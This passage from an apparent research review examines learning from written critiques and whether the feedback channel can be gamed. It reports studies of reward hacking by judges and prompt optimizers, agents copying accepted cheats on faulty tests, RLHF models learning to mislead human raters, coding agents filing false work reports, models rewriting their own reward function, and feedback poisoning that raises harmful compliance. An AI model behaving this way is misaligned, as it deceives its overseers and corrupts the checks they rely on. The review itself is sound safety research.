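The critiques account for only part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues added the components of their method one at a time, starting from ordinary GRPO at 41.2%. Removing the KL penalty raised the score by 1.5 points, adding critique-guided revisions by 0.6, choosing better revisions by 0.7, and giving weight to unlikely words by 3.1. The last two components work on the revisions, so they also depend on the critiques, but most of the gain came from how the training used the revised answers. With critiques that stated only that the answer was wrong, the method still averaged 44.6%.

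In one of their experiments, a weaker Qwen model that knew the correct answers wrote the revisions for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B reached 65.6%, compared with 63.8% with ordinary GRPO. This is encouraging for weak supervision, but the judging relied on the answer key, as it did in Jin and colleagues' work.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested critique-guided exploration on chat and creative writing, which have no answer key. With Qwen3-8B, Critique-GRPO and a reward based on pairwise comparisons both averaged 67.0. The paper's own method scored 69.3. It shows the policy several failed attempts together with all their critiques, so it can combine the good parts of each, and also trains it to revise. In the training curves, this method matched the comparison-based reward's final performance in less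 than half as many steps. *More Than a Score* (2026) brings written guidance of this kind to recommendation systems.

### Critics that go stale

Training on critiques creates a problem that revising a single answer doesn't have. As the policy improves it makes different mistakes, and a critic suited to the old ones becomes less useful. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained agents in four simulated environments: a shopping website, a household, a science laboratory and a search task. They updated the critic along with the policy and rewarded it for the improvement that followed its advice:

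critic's reward = ln((1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1))

Here s₀ is the agent's score before the critique and s₁ its score afterwards, each between 0 and 1. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 gives the critic a reward of 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.29, because the last mistakes are the hardest to find. On the shopping site, critiques that offered only broad guidance fell from 62% of the total early in training to 9% late, and those that pinpointed a specific error rose from 13% to 42%.

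With a 4B Qwen model, the agents averaged 77.9 across the four environments, compared with 70.6 for GRPO. When Li and colleagues froze the critic, the science score dropped to 68.6, against 79.1 for GRPO without any critic, and the household score dropped slightly below GRPO's. The frozen critic also had not been trained to criticize, so staleness may explain only part of the difference. On the shopping site, though, the frozen critic helped early and fell behind later, as one would expect if the agent had outgrown its advice.

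Ye and Benton's proxies also went out of date. When they restarted training on the stories from scratch, proxies updated with critiques of later outputs recovered the whole gain, but the proxy based only on the original model's stories did not. Collecting all the critiques at the outset would therefore lose part of the gain. A human expert has to remain available during training, and an automated critic has to keep learning. Li and colleagues' critic learns from the environment's score, so any error in that score can distort both the critic and the policy.

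### What happens to the text afterwards

Song and colleagues write that distillation "compiles away" the need for feedback. This is the whole benefit for someone using the model, but it removes the text where an overseer could have looked for the lesson. If GEPA adds a bad rule to a prompt, an overseer has a chance of finding and deleting it. After fine-tuning, no sentence in the model corresponds to "avoid clichés" or "check all four directions from every square".

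Ye and Benton's results give a rough measure of this trade-off. Their prompted proxies graded stories with rubrics that a person could read and correct, although training still changed the policy's weights. Training against these prompted proxies recovered at most 35% of the gain, compared with 80% to 100% for the fine-tuned proxies, whose standards were in their weights. A feedback-conditional policy leaves users a little more control, because they can still change the comment in the prompt, but the model's learned associations with that comment are also in its weights.

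A developer can save every critique, but the archive would show only what the expert asked for, not what the model learned. If the expert later decides that one of 7,500 critiques was mistaken, deleting it from the archive doesn't change the model. To undo its effect, the developer would have to retrain both the proxy and the policy or restore older copies of them.

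## Does the content of the critique cause the improvement?

A mistaken critique is hard to remove from a model's weights, but this matters only if the model learned something from the critique. The improvement may come instead from the second try or the acceptance test. If the editor improves just as much when the critiques are wrong, their content isn't causing the improvement. The worst critiques Jin and colleagues tested eliminated the gain on science questions but left most of it on instruction following, so whether the content matters may depend on the task.

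### What a fair test needs

To credit the words of a critique, an experiment has to keep the number of attempts and the acceptance test the same and change only what the editor reads. Each control condition addresses a different explanation:

| What the editor receives instead of a true critique | What it means if the true critique does better |
|---|---|
| The task alone, for a fresh attempt | The gain doesn't come just from extra attempts |
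| Its first answer and a request to revise it | The gain doesn't come just from rereading |
| The verdict "wrong", with no explanation | The explanation adds something to the verdict |
| A shuffled critique, written about another answer | The critique has to fit the answer |
| A false critique of this answer | The critique has to be true |

One comparison is rarely enough, because the control itself can lower performance. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) compared several of these conditions on code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The main test covered 290 cases in which none of a model's eight earlier programs had passed, and each condition allowed four new programs per case. Fresh attempts solved 26 cases, but showing the model its failed program and having it try to correct it solved only 8. Adding facts from running the failed program raised this to 26, while generic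 bullet points in the same layout raised it to 11.

The facts therefore helped in 15 more cases than the placebo, but they only offset the harm of showing the model its own failed code. Without the fresh attempts as a comparison, feedback would have looked clearly successful. The advantage over the placebo also reversed in a small separate sample, and larger models may behave differently. A likely reason for the harm, according to *In-Place Feedback* (2025), is that an old answer left in the conversation can anchor the model to its mistake.

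### Prompts trained on wrong answers

Melcer and colleagues asked whether feedback has to be true when the artifact is a prompt. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout and tested the prompts on GPQA Diamond, Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic. Web of Lies problems require working out which of three people are telling the truth from a set of interlinked accusations, and Multistep Arithmetic problems use invented mathematical operators. These two datasets had 120 test problems each.

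Each run began with a prompt such as "Answer the given multiple choice question" and revised it ten times, using three training questions each time. In some runs, the researchers replaced the answer key with a false one. For GPQA, the false key gave the option after the correct one. For Web of Lies, it gave a random answer, and for arithmetic, it shifted the right answer by a random whole number up to 10. The model then based its feedback on the false key.

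False keys caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of 12 comparisons. The smallest p-value (the probability of a loss at least that large if the key made no difference) was 0.20, above the threshold of 0.0125. Leaving out the key lowered accuracy on Web of Lies in runs without validation, so even a false key may have helped there.

Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mostly taught general habits, such as reasoning step by step, keeping answers within the length limit and not giving up with "unknown". A model can learn these as easily from a false answer key as from a true one. It could also find some of them without any examples. When the researchers asked it only to improve the prompt's quality and accuracy, the new prompts did better than the original on GPQA and arithmetic, though not on Web of Lies. Prompts revised with feedback on training questions did better still on arithmetic,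 so the examples contributed something, even though the correctness of the key made no detectable difference.

The written critique was often unnecessary. In one condition, the model rewrote the prompt directly from its answers and the answer key, without first writing a critique. This did significantly worse than the full sequence only on the Web of Lies task, in the runs without validation.

These null results vary in strength. *Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects a real effect. Melcer and colleagues calculated it for a large effect, a loss of 0.8 standard deviations relative to the variation between runs. The power was 79% for configurations without validation, which had 30 runs each, but 12% for those with validation, which had five runs each. At 12%, the test would miss even a loss that large about seven times out of eight. Ten results can be divided into two groups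 of five in only 252 ways, and the actual division has to be among the three most lopsided to pass the significance threshold. The runs without validation are much better evidence, but their power also falls to about 36% for a loss of half a standard deviation.

False keys may do more damage in the acceptance test. In six exploratory comparisons, the researchers made the validation key false as well as the training key. Accuracy fell significantly in one, on arithmetic (p = 0.024, against a threshold of 0.025). The result is marginal and comes from five runs per condition, but one would expect truth to matter in this test if scores decide which revisions are kept.

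Melcer and colleagues also ran five longer trials per dataset, each going through the same 30 training questions ten times. Prompts optimized on false answers didn't teach the model to give those answers, though training its weights on them for that long normally would. With correct answers, the model's accuracy on the training questions hardly rose after the first pass. An overseer's occasional errors therefore do little harm to a prompt, but the results also suggest that the overseer's correct answers taught the model little beyond general habits.

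### The prompt that banned "unknown"

In one run, a false statement by the critic improved the results. "Unknown" is occasionally the right answer in Web of Lies, because some puzzles don't give enough information to tell whether a person is lying. Usually, though, a model that answers "unknown" has stopped reasoning too early.

The critic in this run was a language model that graded answers without seeing the answer key, which was used only to improve the critic's own prompt. On one puzzle, the solver answered "unknown" for all three people. The critic scored this answer 0 and asserted that all three told the truth, although one person's status was impossible to determine. The next step generalized this critique into a claim that the puzzles always have definite answers, and the revised prompt told the solver to keep reasoning whenever it was inclined to answer "unknown".

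The final prompt had eight sections and did unusually well. To find out why, Melcer and colleagues tested it with each section removed and with each section alone, five times each. The section on "unknown" accounted for the improvement. They call this *prevalence hacking*, because the prompt raises accuracy by ruling out an uncommon answer, in this case "unknown". Feedback from the true answer key had to allow for puzzles where "unknown" was right, so the resulting prompts gave softer advice, such as trying several approaches first. The solver often followed this advice only halfway and gave up anyway.

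This case is evidence against the idea that a critique's content is irrelevant, because the critic's claim changed the prompt and the change raised accuracy. But the claim was false, and the more truthful feedback worked less well. A rising score can therefore show that a critic influenced a model without showing that the critic was right.

Having more candidates to choose from also contributed to the gains in this setting. In a follow-up, Melcer and colleagues varied the number of candidate prompts the model wrote in each round. Choosing among five candidates beat accepting every revision (p = 0.0014), while testing a single candidate before accepting it made no detectable difference (p = 0.44).

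### Shuffled feedback on molecules

Lee and colleagues ran a similar set of controls for Feedback Descent, and there the content mattered a great deal. The scores are averages over the six proteins in their molecule experiments:

| What the editor received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No feedback (independent samples, keeping the best) | 8.13 |
| Only whether the newest molecule beat the previous one | 8.17 |
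| Shuffled feedback, written about other pairs of molecules | 7.81 |
| The real feedback | 9.91 |

Repeated attempts with a bare verdict did hardly better than independent samples, and shuffled feedback did worse. Real feedback beat the bare verdict on all six proteins, but the gap varied. On one protein, real feedback reached 10.62 against 5.86 for the bare verdict, which accounts for almost half of the average difference. On another, the results were only 9.80 against 9.44.

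The editor's changes also followed the feedback. Lee and colleagues showed a language model a new molecule and asked whether the molecule matched the real feedback or a scrambled version more closely. In 400 comparisons, the model chose the real feedback 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

They then shuffled only part of the feedback, on three of the proteins, and concluded that performance degrades gracefully. The scores are too erratic to show how much error the method tolerates, because on two of the three proteins they were higher with half the feedback shuffled than with a quarter.

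The experiment had no control in which the editor saw each molecule's score without comment. The real feedback included the results of the binding simulation and measurements of each molecule's properties, so an editor that received only a verdict lost these numbers as well as the commentary, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A language model can't work out such numbers by reasoning longer about a molecule, which may be why content mattered so much more here than in Melcer and colleagues' experiments.

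### Complaints from real users

Chatbot users often have information the model lacks, even if only about what they meant to ask. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations, such as a user pointing out an error or repeating a request that the model had ignored, and excluded matters of personal taste. They had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revise each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it.

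The researchers also built a set of answers with known errors. They took answers to 500 difficult questions and made four flawed versions of each, each with a different type of error, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a necessary step. They paired the resulting 2,000 answers with matching simulated complaints. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

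| Answers | Editor | Resolved without the complaint | Resolved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |
| Inserted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Inserted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% |

Both versions were revisions, so a second try can't explain the difference. On a subset of the inserted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how much the complaint revealed. Telling the editor only that it was wrong produced about a third of the full gain. Pointing out the problem without giving the solution produced about half of the full gain for Qwen and two thirds for Gemini. The rest required telling the editor how to fix the answer.

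The results for real conversations are less reliable than they appear in the table. The judge decided whether a revision had addressed the complaint, which favours the editor that had read it, and addressing a complaint doesn't always improve an answer. A human annotator also agreed poorly with the judge on these conversations. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for inserted errors. The study also didn't test shuffled or false complaints.

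When the same judge was asked only which revision was better, it chose the one written without the complaint more often for both editors on real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which they found to favour polished style over corrected substance. For the inserted errors, where the evidence is better, they examined cases in which only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the error. Among Gemini's revisions, the judge chose the corrected one only 55% of the time. Researchers who relied on this judge could wrongly conclude that useful feedback was worthless.

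Gemini, the stronger editor, gained less from complaints than Qwen on real conversations (19 points against 27), but it already resolved about 70% of problems without them and so had only about 30 points left to gain. It made better use of complaints when it needed them. Out of 1,000 real complaints, Gemini failed to resolve about 300 unaided and fixed 215 of those, or 72%, when it saw the complaint. Qwen failed on about 740 and fixed 274, or 37%. Gemini's smaller gain therefore doesn't imply that an overseer's comments will stop mattering as models improve.

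An overseer therefore has fewer chances to help, and these mostly involve mistakes the model can't find by rereading its answer. A user who knows what she wanted can still catch some of them. A layperson checking a medical answer for medical errors will probably find that the model has already corrected the ones she could have spotted.

### Good feedback that models don't use

Even when a critique contains what the editor needs, the editor may not use it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how fully models use feedback under nearly ideal conditions. A model attempted a question. If its answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often a worked solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view.

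Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models, received repeated rounds of feedback on nine tasks. They improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off below the *target accuracy*, the score they would have reached by acting on all the feedback. The best models ended 15% to 25% below it on the AIME mathematics competition and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA.

Better feedback helped. On AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 points (eight of the 30 problems) higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On some of the other tasks, being told only that should have been enough. A model that never repeats a wrong choice on a four-option question must be right by its fourth attempt, but the models often returned to the same one or two options.

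Jiang and colleagues looked for an explanation and ruled out several:

- Confidence: models that were surer of their first answer on multiplication problems were no harder to correct.
- Familiarity: how often people looked up the subject of a question on Wikipedia, a rough guide to how much a model has read about it, didn't predict the outcome.
- Complexity: problems that took more steps caused little extra resistance.
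- Unusually hard questions: different models got stuck on different ones.

These tests were correlational, and some covered only one or two models, so they make simple explanations less likely but don't identify the cause. More random sampling made little difference. Forcing the model to avoid its previous answers helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

Another model classified the two Claude versions' remaining failures on four tasks and attributed 63% to 100% of them to the solver not following clear feedback. But some apparent resistance may be a lack of information. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout answered wheat. It was then told to look for the crop that came first, but the feedback could not include the answer, and the model argued for wheat again. Jiang and colleagues count this as resistance, but the feedback contained no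 fact that could have changed the answer.

Acting on feedback can also cause new mistakes. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that some revisions addressed every criticism but broke requirements the earlier answer had met. They also found that some models resubmitted the same answer unchanged.

Models can also follow criticism too readily. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model was told that its answer was wrong even when it was right. It abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. A false verdict therefore does far more harm to a single answer than Melcer and colleagues' false keys did to prompts, probably because only what seems useful across many questions stays in a prompt.

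### When the words matter

In most of these results, the content of a critique mattered when it gave the editor new information, as expected from the information argument. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, tested this more directly as part of 1,750 preregistered optimization runs. In one task, a model had to sort banking questions into 12 categories. The category names weren't in the starting prompt and appeared only in the feedback on wrong answers.

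The optimizer first reached 37% accuracy because it often failed to keep the names. Yang and Shi then added one sentence telling it to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt, and accuracy rose to 86%. On a translation task where the starting prompt already listed every possible label, the same sentence lowered accuracy by 6 points. Feedback thus helped most when it supplied missing facts and the prompt preserved them. An optimizer that started again from the original prompt at each revision lost its earlier lessons. Even with a summary of every failure, it did worse than an optimizer that kept its progress and was given four raw failures.

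The information available to the critic matters for the same reason. Yen and colleagues found that critiques tended to fix far more failures when the critic had the grading rubric. A critic with no extra information can still help. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that having a model criticize its own reasoning improved its revisions in most settings. But such a critic contributes effort and attention, which a stronger model can supply for itself.

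A capable expert may not always need to write a critique, because voting on answers may be enough. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) compared revisions based on experts' written critiques with revisions based only on their votes, for 50 queries. Both raised the median quality rating from 7 to 8, and the difference between them was not significant. The critiques led to the best answer on 22 queries and the votes on 10, so a larger study might find that critiques work better. If not, an expert with little time would do better to vote on more answers than to write critiques of a few.

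A decisive experiment would control what the editor knows. Researchers could leave a rule out of the prompt in half the tasks and state it in the other half, then run every condition in the table of controls on both halves, with the same number of attempts. If critiques work by supplying information, the true critiques should outperform the controls mainly where the rule is hidden. Adding critics with different preferences, such as brevity and background detail, would show whether the outputs shift toward what each critic requests. Repeating the experiment with stronger editors and weaker critics would test the case that matters for oversight.

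Such an experiment would be expensive. It would need nearly 80 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at Melcer and colleagues' significance threshold. Their own experiments cost about $42,500 at list prices, with 30 runs or fewer in most conditions.

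## Can the feedback channel be gamed?

Critiques can make a model's work worse. The supervised model may learn to please the critic instead of doing the task well, just as an RLHF policy may exploit its reward model or human raters. Outsiders may corrupt the feedback, as they may poison preference data in RLHF. The critic may also mislead the model with confident mistakes, as RLHF raters may when they sincerely prefer the wrong answer.

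### Essays that please their judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 college application essays written by people. The same model played two roles. As judge, it scored a draft from 1 to 10 against a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested improvements. As author, it rewrote the essay. After five rounds, the researchers compared three kinds of score for each draft:

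- The *online judge* was the one in the loop, which could see earlier drafts and its own comments on them.
- The *offline judge* was the same model with the same rubric, but it saw one draft at a time and had no influence on the editing.
- Three human annotators, who had studied or taught humanities subjects, also graded each draft on its own.

With GPT-3.5, the online judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues call this *in-context reward hacking* because the model's evaluations improve without its work improving or its weights changing. Grammar was the only part of the rubric on which both the judge's and the humans' scores rose steadily.

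The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, but shared blind spots should have affected the offline judge's scores too. The conversation history seems to have mattered more. When author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, there was a clear gap between the online judge's scores and the human ones, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although a sample of 23 essays per condition could easily miss a modest gap. The results suggest that having a fresh copy of the judge score the final draft would be an easy precaution.

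GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did, and the human scores for its later drafts went up. But systems built on much newer models still exploit their evaluators, so improvements in models have not eliminated the problem.

### Prompts that exploit their evaluators

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt optimization with models released in 2026, mostly for reviewing contracts and other legal documents. In an early prototype, one model, the judge, rated code from 1 to 5, and another rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 each time. Because 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell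 from 0.96 to 0.92, so the useless prompt passed the acceptance test. Like the Web of Lies prompt that banned "unknown", this prompt improved the score by exploiting which answers were common.

Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also describes another case, in which a revised prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. These observations come from one developer's systems, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

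*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) tries to measure how often *prompt hacking* occurs, where an optimized prompt games the evaluation criteria instead of satisfying them as intended. The study used 148 instruction-following prompts on which GPT-4o sometimes failed, and had GPT-5 criticize the outputs and rewrite each prompt. One prompt asked for at least 50 sentences, and the optimizer TextGrad changed this to exactly 65. Other rewrites lowered a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the user had not mentioned.

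PrefPO's developers used a GPT-4.1 judge to compare their method with TextGrad. The judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts as hacks, compared with 37% of PrefPO's. PrefPO compares the outputs of two prompts and revises only the losing one. The developers suspect that this leads to fewer hacks by encouraging smaller changes, but they didn't test that explanation.

The absolute figures are probably too high. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had touched, and no human checked its verdicts. TextGrad's prompts were about 15 times as long as the originals, compared with 5 times for PrefPO's, so the judge had more text to flag. Many of the hacks were also mild. For example, an essay of exactly 65 sentences meets a request for at least 50, although the user needlessly loses some freedom.

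When Singhal and colleagues told the optimizer to make minimal changes, the share of prompts the judge flagged for these hacks fell from 37% to 31%, but the share that passed all 20 test runs also fell, from 82% to 76%.

### A rejected cheat can still spread

An acceptance test can discard a bad revision, but discarding it may not be enough if the editor has already seen it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed this test, and agents could pass it only by taking a shortcut that the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

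Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, the cheating rate was 94% among those who saw a cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those who saw only honest work. Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents who saw these cheats went on to cheat.

Agents may treat an acceptance label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But a rejected cheat still shows agents a method that passes the test, which may be why so many copied it anyway. Feedback Descent has a similar weakness in principle, because its editor keeps reading feedback on candidates that lost. If that feedback describes an exploit, the editor could try it again in a form that the evaluator accepts.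 Vaid didn't test this kind of loop, so the risk is inferred from agents working in teams.

Written warnings helped, but much less when the record showed that an earlier cheat had been accepted. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and restated the rule, 82% of agents cheated when the record marked the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it didn't show whether the cheat had passed. For critique-driven optimization, this suggests that a good critique may not prevent cheating if the acceptance test is flawed.

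Some models were susceptible, but Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

### How RLHF can mislead human raters

In RLHF, the policy may exploit the reward model in ways anyone would notice, such as writing nonsense that scores well. A more serious failure is output that also fools the people whose judgements trained the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this with two models of about 7 billion parameters, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs.

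The researchers then recruited people to check the outputs, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. The share of outputs these raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Raters accepted 65% of wrong answers to the reading questions, up from 41% before RLHF, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

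The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the raters' own tests despite being wrong, partly because Wen and colleagues had rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests. Nobody asked either model to deceive. A detection method that had almost perfectly identified deliberately planted flaws did no better than chance here.

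The raters were competent but had too little time, so they are an example of scarce supervision. A layperson checking medical advice would probably be easier to mislead. But the study used small models that are now old, and it doesn't show how often today's training has the same effect.

Later research found a similar failure with AI judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4B Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems in a format that left no room for reasoning. The model also judged its own answers, without an answer key, and trained on those verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's scores didn't inflate, so the inflation came from the judge's reward, not the training algorithm.

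The room for this kind of inflation depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is the policy's accuracy,

acceptance rate − a = (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − a × (share of right answers rejected)

The gap therefore can't exceed 1 − a. When the policy was right 20% of the time, the maximum gap was 80 points and the observed gap was 74. When the policy could reason and was right 84% of the time, the maximum was 16 points and the observed gap was 9. By this formula, the danger is greatest on the hardest tasks, where people also most need help with supervision.

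Adding judges helped little. In one run, a panel of three models from different developers still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging worked much better, lowering the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 1%. But it worked because the judge could solve about 93% of these problems itself, which a weak critic by definition can't do.

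In practice, people may also receive misleading reports of work they haven't followed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports in which coding agents described their work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of cases where the agent admitted its mistake after a user objected, most of the claims overstated success. The study doesn't show that training caused these claims, but it cites a simulator that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised a judge's scores without making the output more accurate.

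### Corrupted feedback

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that corrupting the feedback to a prompt optimizer could increase a model's compliance with harmful requests by up to 48 percentage points. In one case, a defence that helps the optimizer tell genuine feedback from untrusted text reduced the increase from 23 points to 7.

Much of the corrupted feedback was numerical, so the study doesn't show that written critiques are riskier than scores. Zhao and colleagues compare the threat to poisoned preference data in RLHF, where an attacker controls some of the annotations. They also point out that a score alone gives a reviewer little to inspect. A written critique might look suspicious, but this protects only developers who read it. Privacy rules may prevent them from reading customers' data, and an optimizer may process more comments than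 anyone has time to check.

### Confident but mistaken critics

A critic can mislead a model even if nobody has tampered with the feedback. In RLHF, one rater's mistake affects a single comparison among thousands, so it does lasting harm mainly when many raters make the same mistake. In a loop that revises a single answer, one wrong comment can be enough to mislead the model. The chemistry model described earlier gave up many of its correct answers after a false verdict.

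Telling that model that every answer was wrong lowered its accuracy by 3 to 4 points at an early stage of training and by about 9 points after preference training. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* describes the problem as sharpest after preference training, but the model abandoned about the same share of its correct answers at both stages (31% and 32%). Most of the extra loss may come from having more correct answers to abandon.

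General-purpose models have a similar weakness. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers, relative to advice that agreed with them. The models were also reluctant to change their initial answers. These two tendencies could explain why a model sometimes ignores a good critique and sometimes accepts a bad one.

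The form of the criticism may also matter. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon 4 of 20 correct answers. Critiques that examined its reasoning, without asserting that the answer was wrong, caused few such reversals. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the case for weak critics. A layperson who asks whether the patient's other medicines matter, instead of just saying the advice is wrong, gives the model something to check.

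False feedback can damage prompts, even though the false answer keys that Melcer and colleagues tested did little harm. In one of Wahi's systems, a corrupted label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules so that the results would match the label. Melcer and colleagues' prompts mostly taught general habits, whereas a compliance rule is specific knowledge that one wrong label can directly contradict. Wahi's acceptance test also relied on the training labels, so it was poorly suited to catching the mistake.

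RLHF may make models too deferential to critics. Vaid notes that models trained to produce work that people prefer tend to agree with users' views. An obvious remedy is to train a model on a mixture of true and false critiques and reward it for keeping answers that were already right. There is little direct evidence on how well this works. If a model is instead rewarded for successful revisions, and the critic is nearly always right during training, the model can earn a high reward by following every critique.

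### Speed, persistence and repair

Text can help a model find an exploit quickly. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models tasks that they could complete only by cheating, such as by editing a checklist to suggest that they had done work they hadn't. GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did in 2% of runs when it could see its reward, reflect in writing and try again. More capable models cheated in up to 97% of runs under those conditions. The tasks required cheating, so we can infer little from these rates about ordinary work. They do show that the information argument also applies to cheating, because text that explains a low score can also explain how to get a higher one dishonestly.

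That study compared against independent attempts, not reinforcement learning. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, come closer to comparing the two channels. They built simulations of real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. They also created regulations with planted loopholes, and versions of these set in fictional worlds. A model then tried to earn the highest score under each set of rules. The table shows the share of known loopholes each method found with the same model and number of attempts.

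| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes in fictional settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolving a population of answers | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| All attempts in a single pass | 54% | 44% | 61% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real regulations but had no clear lead on the planted ones. Repeated prompting did worse than a single pass on the real regulations, so it may have been a weak example of optimization through text. The model received descriptions of the loopholes it had already used and instructions not to reuse them, but no critiques of its attempts, so Liu and colleagues didn't compare critiques with rewards.

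How long an exploit lasts depends on where the agent stores what it learned. Among Vaid's agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared with the conversation.

Training can make such exploits persist. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on high-scoring attempts it had found through reflection. In two of three runs, the fine-tuned model occasionally rewrote its own reward function on a task it had not trained on. This never happened after training on attempts made without reflection. The cases were rare and the experiment was small, but the result shows a risk of using critique-guided revisions as training data.

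An exploit in a prompt is easier to undo, and Wahi's system automatically restores the earlier version when repeated repairs fail. But someone has to notice the exploit first, and the score that selected it won't reveal it. Restoring the prompt also won't fix a model already trained on the exploited prompt's outputs.

Gaming is probably also easier to detect in prompts than in weights, since Biddulph and Carroll found that prompts optimized with GEPA contained plain-language descriptions of their exploits. Wen and colleagues tried one method of looking for deception inside a trained model and found nothing useful. Wahi's safeguard, which works for both prompts and weights, is to plant test cases whose official answers are deliberately wrong. A system that "passes" them has probably seen the answer key.

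Weight training has one advantage, because developers can directly limit how far the model's behaviour moves. Suppose the proxy's error on any single answer lies within a range of width M. Wahi shows that optimization can change the proxy's average error by at most

M × √(d / 2)

where d is the KL divergence from the original policy. With M = 1 and d = 0.02, the limit is 0.1. At d = 2 it reaches M and no longer guarantees anything. The same formula applies to a model with a new prompt, but developers usually limit a prompt's length or the number of edits, and one short instruction can change behaviour a great deal.

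A restricted method isn't always safer. In an invented example with five possible answers, Wahi compares an optimizer that can set any probabilities with a restricted one that stands in for prompt editing. The original policy has an average true quality of 0.31. If the evaluator overrates two rare, poor answers, the flexible optimizer raises quality to 0.67 before over-optimization brings it down to 0.40, while the restricted one ends at 0.60. But if the evaluator overrates the most common answer, which is worthless, the restricted optimizer drives quality down to 0.04, because an exploit close to the model's normal behaviour doesn't require a powerful optimizer.

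### The missing experiment

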